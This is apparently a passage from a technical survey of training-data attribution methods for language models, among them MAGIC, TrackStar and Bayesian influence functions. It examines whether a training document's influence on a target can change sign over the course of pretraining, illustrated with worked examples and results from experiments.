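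The largest model in these tests had 120 million parameters. The assumption that gradients stay constant is weakest early in pretraining, when Wang and colleagues saw gradients shrink rapidly. Shorter segments there would reduce the error, but each segment needs its own checkpoints.

### Dynamic Influence Tracker

A researcher may want to know what happened to a document's effect during one part of the run. Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, score a document over any window from step t₁ to step t₂:

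window score = (g_t · gap at step t₂) − (g_t · gap at step t₁)

The gap is the same as in the unrolled formula, so each term is the document's lasting effect at that step. The window score is the change in this effect. Suppose removing a document would raise the target's loss by 0.30 at step 10,000 and by 0.12 at step 20,000. The window score between those steps is −0.18, even though the document helps at both. A negative score can therefore mean that the document's benefit shrank, not that the document did harm. The scores of consecutive windows covering the whole run add up to the document's total effect.

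Xu and Wu calculate a window score with a backward pass like that of Hara and colleagues, starting from the target's gradient at t₂. When they reach t₁, they start a second vector from the target's gradient there and carry both vectors back to the start of the run. At each step that used the document, they take the dot product of the document's gradient and the difference between the two vectors.

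The full method needs the parameters, learning rate and batch at every step up to the end of the window. Storing the parameters alone would take about 117 terabytes for a 410-million-parameter model trained for 143,000 steps, at two bytes per number. Xu and Wu describe a version that uses checkpoints and needs far less storage.

For a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, full-run scores had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the results of leave-one-out retraining, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for the classical influence function. The largest model tested was an image classifier with 86 million parameters, tracked through a single pass of fine-tuning, so it's unclear how well the method would work over a long pretraining run.

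### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the product without approximating it. They give each document a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss during training. If the initial parameters and the data order are fixed, the weights completely determine the target's final loss. The derivative of this loss with respect to the weights, taken through the whole training run, is called the metagradient. It is negative for a helpful document, so its sign is reversed here. The calculation runs backwards:

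1. Compute the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the final training state. With Adam, the state includes the two running averages as well as the parameters.
2. Load the state and batch of the preceding step, and calculate how a small change in each document's weight at that step would have changed the final loss.
3. Carry the gradient back through the update to the earlier state, and repeat.
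4. Add up each document's contributions from all the steps that used it.

The third step carries the gradient back through the update, which multiplies it by the exact factor for that update. With Adam, this factor includes the effects on the running averages that the SGD formula leaves out.

Saving every training state would take even more storage than Dynamic Influence Tracker needs, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training. For T steps, it keeps about log T states at a time and reruns about T log T steps. In practice, each target takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A single metagradient predicts the effect of removing any set of documents, but only for one target. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the results for many targets as an influence matrix with one metagradient per row. MAGIC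 needs a separate backward pass for each row.

MAGIC gives an exact derivative, not the exact effect of removing a document, so its score in the lighthouse example is still zero.

The derivative is also useful only if training responds smoothly to the weights, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, a simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and score only the documents that come afterwards. In pretraining, this would exclude the documents at the start, which had the highest scores in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC's scores matched the results of retraining over short stretches of pretraining but not over a full run.

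### Scores from the final checkpoint alone

Other methods score documents with the last checkpoint only. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed TrackStar to make attribution practical for a full pretraining corpus. They pretrained a model with eight billion parameters and searched its entire corpus of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar first converts the gradient g_z of each text z into a shorter, corrected vector:

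G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (g_z / √V)

- V is the optimizer's running average of squared gradients. Dividing by its square root stops parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating.
- P is a random projection that compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
- R approximates the curvature from the gradients of training texts and test questions. It reduces the weight of features that all the questions share, such as their wording.

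The score is the cosine similarity of G(d) and G(t), which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Without this division, documents with very large gradients would rank high for almost every target. But the division also discards the size of each document's gradient, which matters because a larger gradient would move the model further in a training step.

The corpus has 365 million passages, so storing all the vectors at two bytes per number would take about 48 terabytes. Once they are stored, each new target requires only one gradient computation and a search.

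To test the scores, Chang and colleagues trained the final checkpoint for one step on a single high-scoring text and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Texts chosen by TrackStar raised that probability more than texts chosen by the other methods they compared, but a keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact. The candidates were 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia rather than passages from the pretraining corpus. That is reasonable for measuring which texts help the model now, but it doesn't show where the model learned the fact.

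Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, make this distinction explicit. They consider the common case of a researcher who has only the finished model. Such a model, they argue, cannot show how much a document contributed to it, only how sensitive it is to the document now. As a standard for measuring sensitivity, they propose further training:

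1. Train the final model further on the full dataset.
2. Start again from the same final model and train it further without the document.
3. Subtract the target's loss after the first run from its loss after the second, and average the result over many random data orders.

A positive result means the document would help in further training. The comparison with the first run is needed because an unfinished model keeps changing no matter what data it trains on.

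Wei and colleagues show that a first-order approximation of this procedure gives the gradient dot product, which is equivalent to TracIn with only the final checkpoint. A second-order approximation gives the damped influence function. In experiments on tabular data, dot products agreed well with short further training, but less well as training continued. Classical influence functions agreed more steadily but never matched the dot products' best results. Agreement was much lower for images and text. The Bayesian influence function also measures influence at a single checkpoint, by randomly perturbing the checkpoint's parameters.

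A dot product at one checkpoint can predict influence poorly even over a short window of training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested the dot product and MAGIC on such windows, against the same retrained models. The dot product had an LDS close to zero, while MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99.

The classical influence function, computed at the end of training, can also mispredict the effect of removing data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, scored fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a language model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models, they deleted the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5% of examples, or doubled their weight, and retrained. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted.

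### Comparing scores from different checkpoints

If a document's score falls from 0.1 at one checkpoint to 0.001 at a later one, the document may have become less relevant to the target, or the scale of the scores may have changed. If the document's and target's gradients both shrink to a tenth of their length and keep their directions, their dot product falls to a hundredth. TracIn scores also depend on the learning rate at each checkpoint, and influence functions depend on the curvature. With a damping constant λ of 0.1, an increase in curvature h from 0.01 to 1 reduces the factor 1/(h + λ) from about 9.1 to 0.9, even if the gradients are the same.

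The target's loss also changes during training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained a language model with 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic, then used it to study problems of a kind missing from the training data. From each of four checkpoints, they repeatedly trained for 100 more steps, leaving out a random 1% of the data each time. The typical effect on the target's loss (its standard deviation across the removals) fell from 0.000266 at the first checkpoint to 0.0000061 at the last, a factor of about 44. Over the same period, the loss itself fell from 0.342 to 0.00055, a factor of about 600. Relative to the remaining loss, the effect therefore rose from 0.08% to about 1.1%. Whether the data appears to matter less or more as training continues depends on whether the effect is measured in absolute terms or relative to the remaining loss.

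Dividing influence scores by the learning rate removes the effect of the learning rate schedule, and using cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient length. However, cosine similarity can give a high score to a document that the model has almost fully learned, even though the document's tiny remaining gradient may be mostly noise.

Xu and Wu instead standardise the scores within each pass over the data, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Standardising and ranking both show which documents matter most at a given time, but neither preserves the boundary between helpful and harmful scores. Suppose documents A, B and C have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 early on and 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 later. A's standardised score goes from about +1.2 to −1.2, and its rank goes from first to last, even though A helps both times. Claims that a document has turned from helpful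 to harmful should therefore be based on the signs of the original scores.

Rankings can still show whether the differences between checkpoints go beyond scale. For a neural network trained on handwritten digits, Xu and Wu found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.18 between scores from the early and late stages. Scores from the middle stage had a correlation of 0.81 with those for the full run, compared with 0.20 for the late stage. For newsgroup posts, the correlation between the early and late stages was 0.57, so how much the ranking changes depends a lot on the data.

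### When opposite effects cancel

A sum over checkpoints hides changes in the direction of a document's influence. If a document scores +0.3 at an early checkpoint and −0.3 at a late one, its TracInCP score is zero, the same as for a document that never had any effect. When early gradients are much larger, early scores can also dominate the sum and hide later harm. Keeping the score for each checkpoint avoids both problems and takes no extra calculation, since TracInCP computes these scores anyway.

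If the model trained on the document at each of those points, TracIn's sum describes how much training on it lowered the loss in total. The sum is also useful for deciding whether to include a document that will appear at a random time, because the document's average score is its expected immediate benefit. A document that helps early and harms late by the same amount has an expected benefit of zero, but someone who can choose when to use it needs the separate scores.

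Adding the unrolled contributions of each use, as in MAGIC, is the right way to measure a document's total effect on the final model. If two uses of a document change the final loss by equal and opposite amounts, removing both should leave the loss about the same. Adding dot products from different checkpoints doesn't capture this cancellation, because it ignores how later updates changed each contribution.

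Averaging over documents can cause a similar problem. In Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, worked examples and simple number facts each had an average score close to zero. Yet both were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of text blocks, and among the most harmful 5%, as in the corpus overall. When the researchers removed all worked examples and continued training from a checkpoint, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, which probably explains part of this difference. Even so, the model clearly depended on the worked examples despite their near-zero average score.

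### Choosing a method

| Method | Treatment of later updates | What it needs | Main cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Leaves them out | Several checkpoints | One gradient per document and checkpoint | Current helpfulness, summed over checkpoints |
| SOURCE | Averages them within segments | A few checkpoints per run | Classical influence function, times the number of checkpoints | Total effect, averaged over data orders |
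| Dynamic Influence Tracker | Follows them to two chosen steps | Every step up to the end of the window, or checkpoints for an approximation | A backward pass per target and window | Change in lasting effect |
| MAGIC | Follows them exactly | A repeatable run with optimizer states | Three to five training runs per target | Total effect in one run, for small changes in weight |
| TrackStar | None to follow | Final model and optimizer averages | One stored gradient per document | Current helpfulness at the end, without gradient size |
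| Further training | Runs new ones | Final model and training data | Extra training for each document and data order | Current helpfulness over more than one step |

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use the more accurate methods had to write much of the software. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open-source library with the first public implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. The library can store compressed gradients for repeated searches, or score documents as it reads them without storing their gradients. It also offers another way to save states for MAGIC. The original method saves very few states and reruns many steps. The alternative needs more disk space, which grows with the square root of the number of steps, but its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

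Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times on subsets of the data. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. They recommend the method closest to full unrolling that time and computing power allow. However, the test measures total effects, so it gives little evidence of how well TrackStar finds documents that would help in the next step. The test also used fine-tuning, which is far shorter than pretraining.

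## Can the same document help early and harm later?

A TracInCP sum can hide a document's change from helpful to harmful, which matters only if such changes happen. The earlier two-parameter example shows that they can. The target's loss is lowest at a = 2, b = 1 and the document's at a = 1, b = −1. At (0, 0), training on the document helps, because both losses fall as a increases and this outweighs the harm from lowering b. Suppose other documents then move the model to (1, 0). The document's gradient becomes (0, 1) and the target's (−1, −1), so their dot product falls from +1 to −1. The model has already learned what the document and the target agree on, so training on the document now only lowers b, which raises the target's loss.

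Lee and colleagues argue that the same document can help early and harm later in real training, and that this happens mostly when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. They expect influence scores to peak or change sign around these transitions. To look for such changes, they chose the Bayesian influence function because it makes sense at any checkpoint, including one far from a minimum of the loss.

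### A score from random perturbations

The Bayesian influence function starts from a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single trained model. The probability of each parameter setting is proportional to exp(−total training loss) times a prior. The exponential factor favors settings with low loss, and the prior gives the settings' relative weights before any training data is considered.

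Extra weight on a document shifts probability towards settings where that document's loss is low. If the target's loss also tends to be low there, the target's average loss falls. Differentiating this average with respect to the document's weight gives

fall in average target loss, per unit of extra weight = Cov(ℓ_d, ℓ_t)

where ℓ_d and ℓ_t are the losses of the document and the target. Cov is their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their own means.

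Suppose there are only two settings, each with a probability of 50%. The document's loss is 1 at the first and 2 at the second, and the target's loss is 1 and 3, so their covariance is 0.5. An extra weight of 0.1 on the document changes the probabilities to about 52.5% and 47.5%, which lowers the target's average loss from 2 to 1.95. The formula predicts the same drop, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A helpful document has a positive covariance, although the papers on this method put a minus sign in front of the covariance.

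Nobody can compute the full distribution for a large neural network, and researchers usually want a score for one particular checkpoint. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, therefore confine the distribution to the checkpoint's neighbourhood, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from it. They draw samples as follows:

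1. Start from the checkpoint's parameters.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch of training data, with a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise.
3. Record the losses of all the documents and targets at the new parameters.
4. Repeat hundreds of times, usually in several independent chains, and compute the covariance of each pair of recorded losses.

This procedure doesn't require computing the Hessian, H. Kreer and colleagues show that if the checkpoint is at a minimum and the loss around it is roughly quadratic, the largest term in the covariance is the classical influence function, g_t · (H + γI)⁻¹ g_d, where the damping constant γ is the strength of the pull.

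A smaller term depends on the curvature of the two losses and can be positive even where both gradients are zero. For example, the lighthouse document's gradient-based scores are zero at the end of training. With a pull of strength 1, the sampler would move c around its learned value of 1 with a variance of 0.5. The document and the target both have the loss ½(c − 1)², so their covariance is 0.125. This score is positive, which is correct for a helpful document, but its size depends on the strength of the pull, so it isn't an estimate of the 0.5 rise in loss from removing the document.

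Only the sampler's gradient steps need training data. The losses can be recorded on any text, including documents that the model will reach later in the run, so a document can have an influence score before the model has seen it. Lee and colleagues explain that the score describes the effect of a small change in the document's weight in the training loss. That weight starts at 1 if the document has already been used and at 0 if it hasn't, so an unseen document's score describes the effect of starting to add it. Both kinds of score are closer to current helpfulness than to lasting effect. They are also calculated the same way, so a score doesn't show whether the model has trained on the document.

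Each draw requires recomputing the loss on every text, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of texts. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, Hoogland, a co-author of both papers, says the method scales better with model size but worse with dataset size. Conference slides by Kreer and colleagues list current limits of about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens, which is far less text than a full Pythia run uses. The method still suits a study that needs many checkpoints and relatively few texts, and it scores every pair of tokens without extra computation.

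The Bayesian score's accuracy on language models is less encouraging. Kreer and colleagues found that it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC for a small image classifier. But when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian score had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain gradient dot product. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling methods and expect better samplers to close it. Lee and colleagues also use Pythia-14M to track influence during pretraining, so their individual scores may be quite inaccurate, though averaging over many tokens should remove some of the noise.

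### Why a transition could change the sign

In a simple statistical model with one best setting of its parameters, more data makes the distribution narrower around that setting. A neural network has many equally good settings. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning in such models. With n training examples, the probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

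F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss at the best point in the region, and λ measures how complex the solution is. The first term grows faster with n than the second, so a simple solution can be favored while data is scarce, and a more accurate, more complex one can be favored later.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.5 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.4 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 607, so nearly all the probability is on the simple solution. With 2,000 examples, they are about 1,076 and 1,028, so nearly all of it is on the complex one. The switch happens at around 1,460 examples, and the complex solution's probability rises from 5% to 95% over a span of only about 70 examples. Lee and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition, by analogy with physics.

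During the switch, the two losses can vary together for two reasons: because the parameters vary within each region, or because some samples come from the old region and others from the new one. The law of total covariance separates these:

Cov(ℓ_d, ℓ_t) = average covariance within the regions + p(1 − p) D_d D_t

Here p is the probability of the new region, D_d is the document's average loss in the old region minus its average loss in the new one, and D_t is the same difference for the target. The second term comes from each region's average loss minus the overall average. For the document, this is pD_d in the old region and −(1 − p)D_d in the new one. Multiplying each value by the corresponding value for the target, weighting by the region's probability, and adding the results gives (1 − p)p² D_d D_t + p(1 − p)² D_d D_t, which simplifies to p(1 − p) D_d D_t.

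Suppose the covariance within each region is +0.02, and the new solution lowers the document's loss by 0.6 but raises the target's by 0.4. Then D_d D_t = 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24.

| Probability of the new region | Within regions | Between regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 5% | +0.02 | −0.011 | +0.009 |
| 50% | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| 95% | +0.02 | −0.011 | +0.009 |
| 100% | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |

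The document is helpful before and after the transition but harmful in the middle, when the new region's probability is between about 9% and 91%. If the new solution lowered both losses, the between-region term would be positive, and the document's helpfulness would peak instead. The peak would be highest for the texts whose losses change most, so Lee and colleagues suggest using peaks to identify the texts that characterise a transition.

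The between-region term disappears once the switch is complete, so it can't explain a lasting change of sign. For the change to last, the covariance within the new region must have a different sign from the covariance within the old one. The theory allows this but doesn't determine which pairs of texts it will affect.

The law of total covariance holds for any distribution and any division into regions, but it is uncertain whether ordinary training passes through such transitions. An SGD run has one set of parameters at each step, not a distribution over them, and it progresses by taking more steps rather than by conditioning on more data. Hoogland writes that the theory isn't yet developed enough to cover stochastic optimization, and Lee and colleagues call this the main theoretical gap in their work. They respond that they use the Bayesian theory only as a source of predictions, which they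 then test on networks trained in the usual way. They point to earlier studies that used this approach to find stages of learning in small transformers.

The sampler's pull keeps its draws close to one checkpoint, so they include the between-region term only if they reach both regions. At a checkpoint that is still far from a minimum, the sampler's gradient steps also continue the training, so many losses may fall together over the draws, which alone can produce a positive covariance.

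### Dogs, cats and sparrows

To test the idea where they could check every step, Lee and colleagues trained a tiny network to output the features of eight objects, 15 features in all. The objects form a hierarchy, with animals and plants at the top, then finer groups such as mammals and birds, then individual objects such as dog and cat. The network is linear, so its two layers only multiply the input by two matrices in turn, with 50 hidden units between them. It started with very small random weights and trained for 10,000 epochs, taking one step on all eight objects in each epoch.

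Such a network learns the broad distinctions first. If s is how strongly a distinction shows in the data and g₀ is the network's initial strength on it, gradient descent takes a time of about

(τ / 2s) log(s / g₀)

to learn half of it, where τ sets the time scale. With g₀ = 0.001, a distinction with s = 2 is half learned after 1.9τ and one with s = 1 after about 3.5τ. The difference between animals and plants involves all eight objects and is the strongest, so it comes first.

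The influence of dog on sparrow was positive while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, and negative while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The influence of dog on pine was negative during the first period, because the network had to learn to treat the two differently.

The one-step dot product shows why. Each object has its own input, so two objects affect each other only through the second layer. For dog and sparrow, the dot product comes to

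(r_dog · r_sparrow) × (h_dog · h_sparrow)

where r is the difference between an object's correct and predicted features, and h is the list of hidden values for the object. Suppose the network can't yet tell animals from plants and predicts "moves" at ½ and "has roots" at ½ for everything. The errors for dog and sparrow are then both (½, −½), and their dot product is ½. The hidden values are also similar at this point, so training on dog helps sparrow. Later the network knows that both are animals but predicts "fur" at ½ and "feathers" at ½ for each. The errors are now (½, −½) for dog and (−½, ½) for sparrow, and their dot product is −½. As the hidden values for the two animals are still similar, a step that adds fur to dog also adds it to sparrow.

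Lee and colleagues' map of the hidden values fits this explanation. The points for different objects start together and branch apart at the times when influence peaks.

They checked the sampled scores by retraining. In one test, they set dog's input and features to zero for the whole run and compared the other objects' losses with those in the original run at each point in training. The differences followed a similar pattern to the Bayesian scores, including the changes of sign. A similar pattern also appeared in a formula for influence that they derived for this network and in the damped classical influence function calculated at successive checkpoints, so the sign change doesn't depend on the Bayesian method.

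In another test, Lee and colleagues removed dog for only 100 epochs at a time, at starting points 200 epochs apart, and added up the change in another object's loss during each window. Removing dog raised cat's loss the most at around epoch 3,000 and lowered it the most at around epoch 6,000, when dog's score for cat was at its most harmful. The critical period for sparrow came earlier than cat's, as expected, since sparrow shares only the broader category with dog. This is strong evidence that the same example can help at one time and harm at another.

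However, the Bayesian scores agree with retraining partly because Lee and colleagues tried many sampler settings and presented the ones whose scores correlated best with the leave-one-out results. They reply that they had first narrowed the range of settings by checking which ones recovered the known complexity of linear networks, and that the correlation changed smoothly as they varied the settings. The retraining results, which don't depend on a sampler, also show the change of sign.

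The experiment also doesn't test the Bayesian explanation, because the order of learning in this network follows directly from the equations of gradient descent. The harm was probably temporary too, since the network has enough capacity to learn every object perfectly. With enough training, sparrow's loss should approach zero whether or not dog is in the data, so dog mainly changes how fast the network learns sparrow at each stage.

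### Brackets and repeated text

For real language models, Lee and colleagues computed scores between individual tokens at a series of public Pythia-14M checkpoints. They used 600 short sequences from the Pile and four sampling chains of 200 draws. They replaced each covariance with a correlation because a few tokens with very variable losses can otherwise dominate, whereas correlations always lie between −1 and 1. They then sorted the tokens into classes, such as parts of words, ends of words, formatting, and opening and closing delimiters (brackets, for example). Finally, they averaged the scores for each pair of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

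One class, induction patterns, consists of tokens that complete a pair already present in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs once and "Ada" appears again later, the "Lovelace" that follows it belongs to this class. Language models learn to predict such tokens with induction heads, components that find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

The average influence between induction tokens began to rise at around step 128, kept rising for about 30,000 steps, and then fell. Lee and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of Pythia's internal circuits found that the induction mechanism appeared and peaked at about the same times. But common word pairs such as "of the" also count as induction patterns when they recur in a text, and a model can learn them without copying anything. The earliest part of the rise may come from learning these pairs.

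A more controlled experiment by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a new Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They then made sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first, so a model can predict the second half only by copying. No two sequences had any tokens in common, so a connection between them can't come from shared words. The sampler's gradient steps used only ordinary text from the Pile.

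The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. Influence between unrepeated halves, or between repeated and unrepeated halves, did not change this way. The heads that later became induction heads started copying more just before the influence rose, so the peak accompanies the transition, as Lee and colleagues predicted, but doesn't give advance warning.

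The influence between opening and closing delimiters changed sign most clearly. Very early in training, tokens of each class helped the model predict the other. They soon began to hurt those predictions instead, and the harm grew as the model learned to tell the two classes apart. As with dog and sparrow, predicting that some kind of bracket is likely helps at first, but later the model has to predict which kind.

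The average for a whole class can hide opposite trends within it, though. Lee and colleagues separated the brackets by type and found that opening and closing brackets of the same type came to help each other as training continued, except for parentheses. The pattern held for curly, square and angle brackets. A model that has learned about "{" might well benefit from an example of "}", even if opening and closing delimiters generally interfere with each other.

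The sign can also depend on how the score is calculated. Kreer and colleagues found that pictures of oranges helped an image classifier recognise a lemon according to the Bayesian score, but hurt according to EK-FAC. They suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, since oranges teach the model about fruit in general but blur the differences between fruits. The sampler's settings control this level of detail. If the same settings pick up coarser patterns at some checkpoints than at others, a document's score might change sign even though the effect of training on it stays the same.

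Lee and colleagues reply that the overall pattern in Pythia-14M didn't vary much between the settings they tried. They report two values for the weight of the data, one four times the other, and two for the strength of the pull, one twice the other. For the published plots, they used the settings under which a token's 30 most influential neighbours best predicted its class. This is a reasonable way to find settings sensitive to the classes, but it doesn't test whether a negative score means training on one token would raise the loss on another.

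### Emphasising induction at different times

Lee and colleagues therefore also intervened in training. They trained a three-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for 15,000 steps on the Pile. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four, each time during a different 500-step window. The paper describes five runs but lists six windows, starting at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. A control run had no extra weight, and all the runs had the same initial parameters and data order.

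In the control run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000, and the measure of their copying behaviour peaked at about step 9,000. The influence between induction tokens increased slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that. The effect of the extra weight depended on the window:

| When the extra weight applied | Influence between induction tokens in the control run | Effect on induction heads |
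|---|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | Low, rising slowly | Delayed, or no stable heads |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Starting to rise faster | Similar to the control, but copying stayed strong for longer after its peak |
| After step 3,000 | Rising fast | Earlier formation, at about step 5,000 in the fastest case |

In the runs with windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, copying increased sharply during the window. The same kind of data sped up learning a skill at one time and slowed it at another, in the opposite order from the dog and sparrow example. This is the study's best evidence that timing matters for a language model, because it shows a change in what the model learned, not just in a score.

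It is less clear why the early data was harmful. The model may not have been ready for induction in particular, but multiplying part of the loss by four makes those tokens dominate the gradient, which could disrupt early learning whatever the tokens are. The experiment didn't test this, because its only comparison was a run with no extra weight on any tokens. There is also reason to be cautious about single runs, since Kwok and colleagues' networks ended up in different regions after a tiny early change. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds, and with extra weight on other kinds of tokens, would help separate these explanations.

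Lee and colleagues also chose the windows from a run that had already finished, so they could see when influence started to rise quickly in the control run and compare the interventions with it. Someone training a large model for the first time would have to recognise the start of that rise during training.

### From tokens to documents

None of the language-model experiments measured a change of sign for a whole document. A document's effect on a target combines the effects of thousands of tokens from many classes. Suppose a tenth of its tokens change from +0.05 to −0.05 for some target, while the rest stay at +0.01. The document's average score falls from 0.014 to 0.004, so it still helps. The effect of a short file full of brackets could change sign even if a novel's wouldn't.

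Whether a document helps or harms depends just as much on the choice of target. In the toy experiment, dog helped cat at about the same time as it harmed sparrow. A document about dogs could similarly start to harm performance on questions about birds while still helping on questions about mammals. For a broad target, such as the loss on a large validation set, many of these changes may cancel out.

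A document's effect on the loss depends on covariances, whereas correlations show how consistently two classes rise and fall together. The correlation and covariance always have the same sign for a single pair of tokens, but their averages over many pairs can have opposite signs. For example, if one pair has a correlation of +0.8 and a covariance of +0.001, and another has a correlation of −0.2 and a covariance of −0.1, the average correlation is positive but the average covariance is negative.

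An effect can also change direction without any change in the stage of learning. When Luo and colleagues deleted fine-tuning examples or gave them more weight, the effects were unstable throughout training. Trying other weights revealed no consistent relationship between the size of the change and its effect. Unlike the toy results, these fluctuations had no clear connection to what the model was learning at the time, and some may be noise.

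## Which kinds of text matter early in pretraining, and which late?

The choice of target can affect whether a kind of text seems to matter early or late in training, so Nishida and colleagues try to avoid choosing one. They score each training example by how far its update moves the model's parameters towards their values at the end of the run. In models with at least 410 million parameters, scientific and technical text was common among the lowest-scoring examples in the first half of training and less common among them later, while literary text showed the opposite trend.

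### Progress towards the final model

Let θ_final be the parameters at the end of the run. The squared distance from the current parameters θ to θ_final is the sum of the squared differences over all parameters. A batch's contribution is the drop in this squared distance during its training step. If the step moves the parameters by Δ, then

batch contribution = 2 Δ · (θ_final − θ) − Δ · Δ

The first term is large when the step is long and points towards the final model. The second term subtracts the squared length of the step, which penalises overshooting.

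To divide the contribution among the examples in a batch, Nishida and colleagues assume plain SGD. The step is then the sum of the examples' own updates, Δ_d = −η g_d (with the batch size included in η), and each example gets

example contribution = 2 Δ_d · (θ_final − θ) − Δ_d · Δ

Suppose a model with two parameters still has to move by (3, 4), a squared distance of 25. The two examples in a batch have the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leave (2, 3) to go, a squared distance of 13. Their contributions are 6 − 1 = 5 and 8 − 1 = 7, which add up to the drop of 12. Near the end of the run, with only (0.4, 0) to go, a step of (1, 0) overshoots and raises the squared distance from 0.16 to 0.36, so its contribution is −0.2. Nishida and colleagues call examples with negative contributions "opponents".

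The exact score requires the parameters at every step. With saved checkpoints alone, Nishida and colleagues treat everything between two consecutive checkpoints, θ_a and θ_b, as one large step that starts at θ_a. Their formula then simplifies to

example contribution ≈ 2 Δ_d · (θ_final − midpoint of θ_a and θ_b)

This measure is a version of the one-step dot product that replaces the target's loss with the squared distance to the final model. Its target is therefore the final model's parameters rather than a text or a task.

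The distance between two models' parameters is an imperfect measure of how differently the models behave. In a linear network with two layers, doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second moves the parameters a long way but leaves the outputs unchanged. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a measure based on the model's predictions would take much more computation.

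### A peak in the middle of the run

The study covers 18 training runs with 154 checkpoints each. Six are runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile without near-duplicates. The other 12 are runs from *PolyPythias* of models with 160 or 410 million parameters. For each interval between checkpoints, Nishida and colleagues sampled examples from the batches the model trained on in that interval. Each example is a sequence of 2,048 tokens, which may contain parts of several documents.

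In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution of 1,000 sampled examples rose after the early stage, peaked at around step 40,000 and then fell until the end of the run. Some of this fall occurs because contribution is defined as the reduction in squared distance to the final parameters, so a step of the same length counts for more when the model is further from them. For example, if a model moves straight to its final parameters in ten steps of length 1, the first step reduces the squared distance from 100 to 81, a contribution of 19, and the last reduces it from 1 to 0, a contribution of 1. The learning rate also falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of a Pythia run, which shortens the late steps.

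The low contributions early in the run are more informative, because the same geometry should make them high. The learning rate reaches its maximum within the first 2,000 steps, so small updates are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The early updates probably point less directly at the final model. The timing of the peak in contributions also fits other evidence about these models. *PolyPythias* describes a first phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when models start to encode grammatical and other linguistic information, and a second between 10,000 and 100,000, when most of the benchmark improvement occurs.

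Until about step 70,000, 0–1% of the examples were opponents. Their share then rose to about 6% at step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end. A fairly small change in the distribution could produce this increase. If contributions followed a bell curve, a drop in their average from 2.3 to 1.3 standard deviations above zero would raise the share of examples below zero from 1% to 10%.

An opponent can still be a useful text. Its update moves the parameters away from where this run happened to end, but might still lower the loss on every relevant test. Towards the end of training, the remaining path is short and depends partly on which batches come next, so a useful example's update could easily point in another direction.

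Repeated data may also contribute to the rise in opponents. The version of the Pile without near-duplicates has 207 billion tokens, according to Biderman and colleagues, so these Pythia models begin a second pass over it at around step 98,700. The share of opponents had already reached 6% by then, so repetition could explain only some of the later increase.

### Harder text

Nishida and colleagues measured difficulty by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. They used perplexities from the final 12-billion-parameter model to divide the examples in each interval into five groups of equal size.

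Early and late in training, each group accounted for about 20% of the total contribution. In the middle, the share of the hardest group rose to about 25% and the share of the easiest fell to about 15%. The hardest group's larger share disappeared before the end of training, so the pattern isn't a simple progression from easy to hard text.

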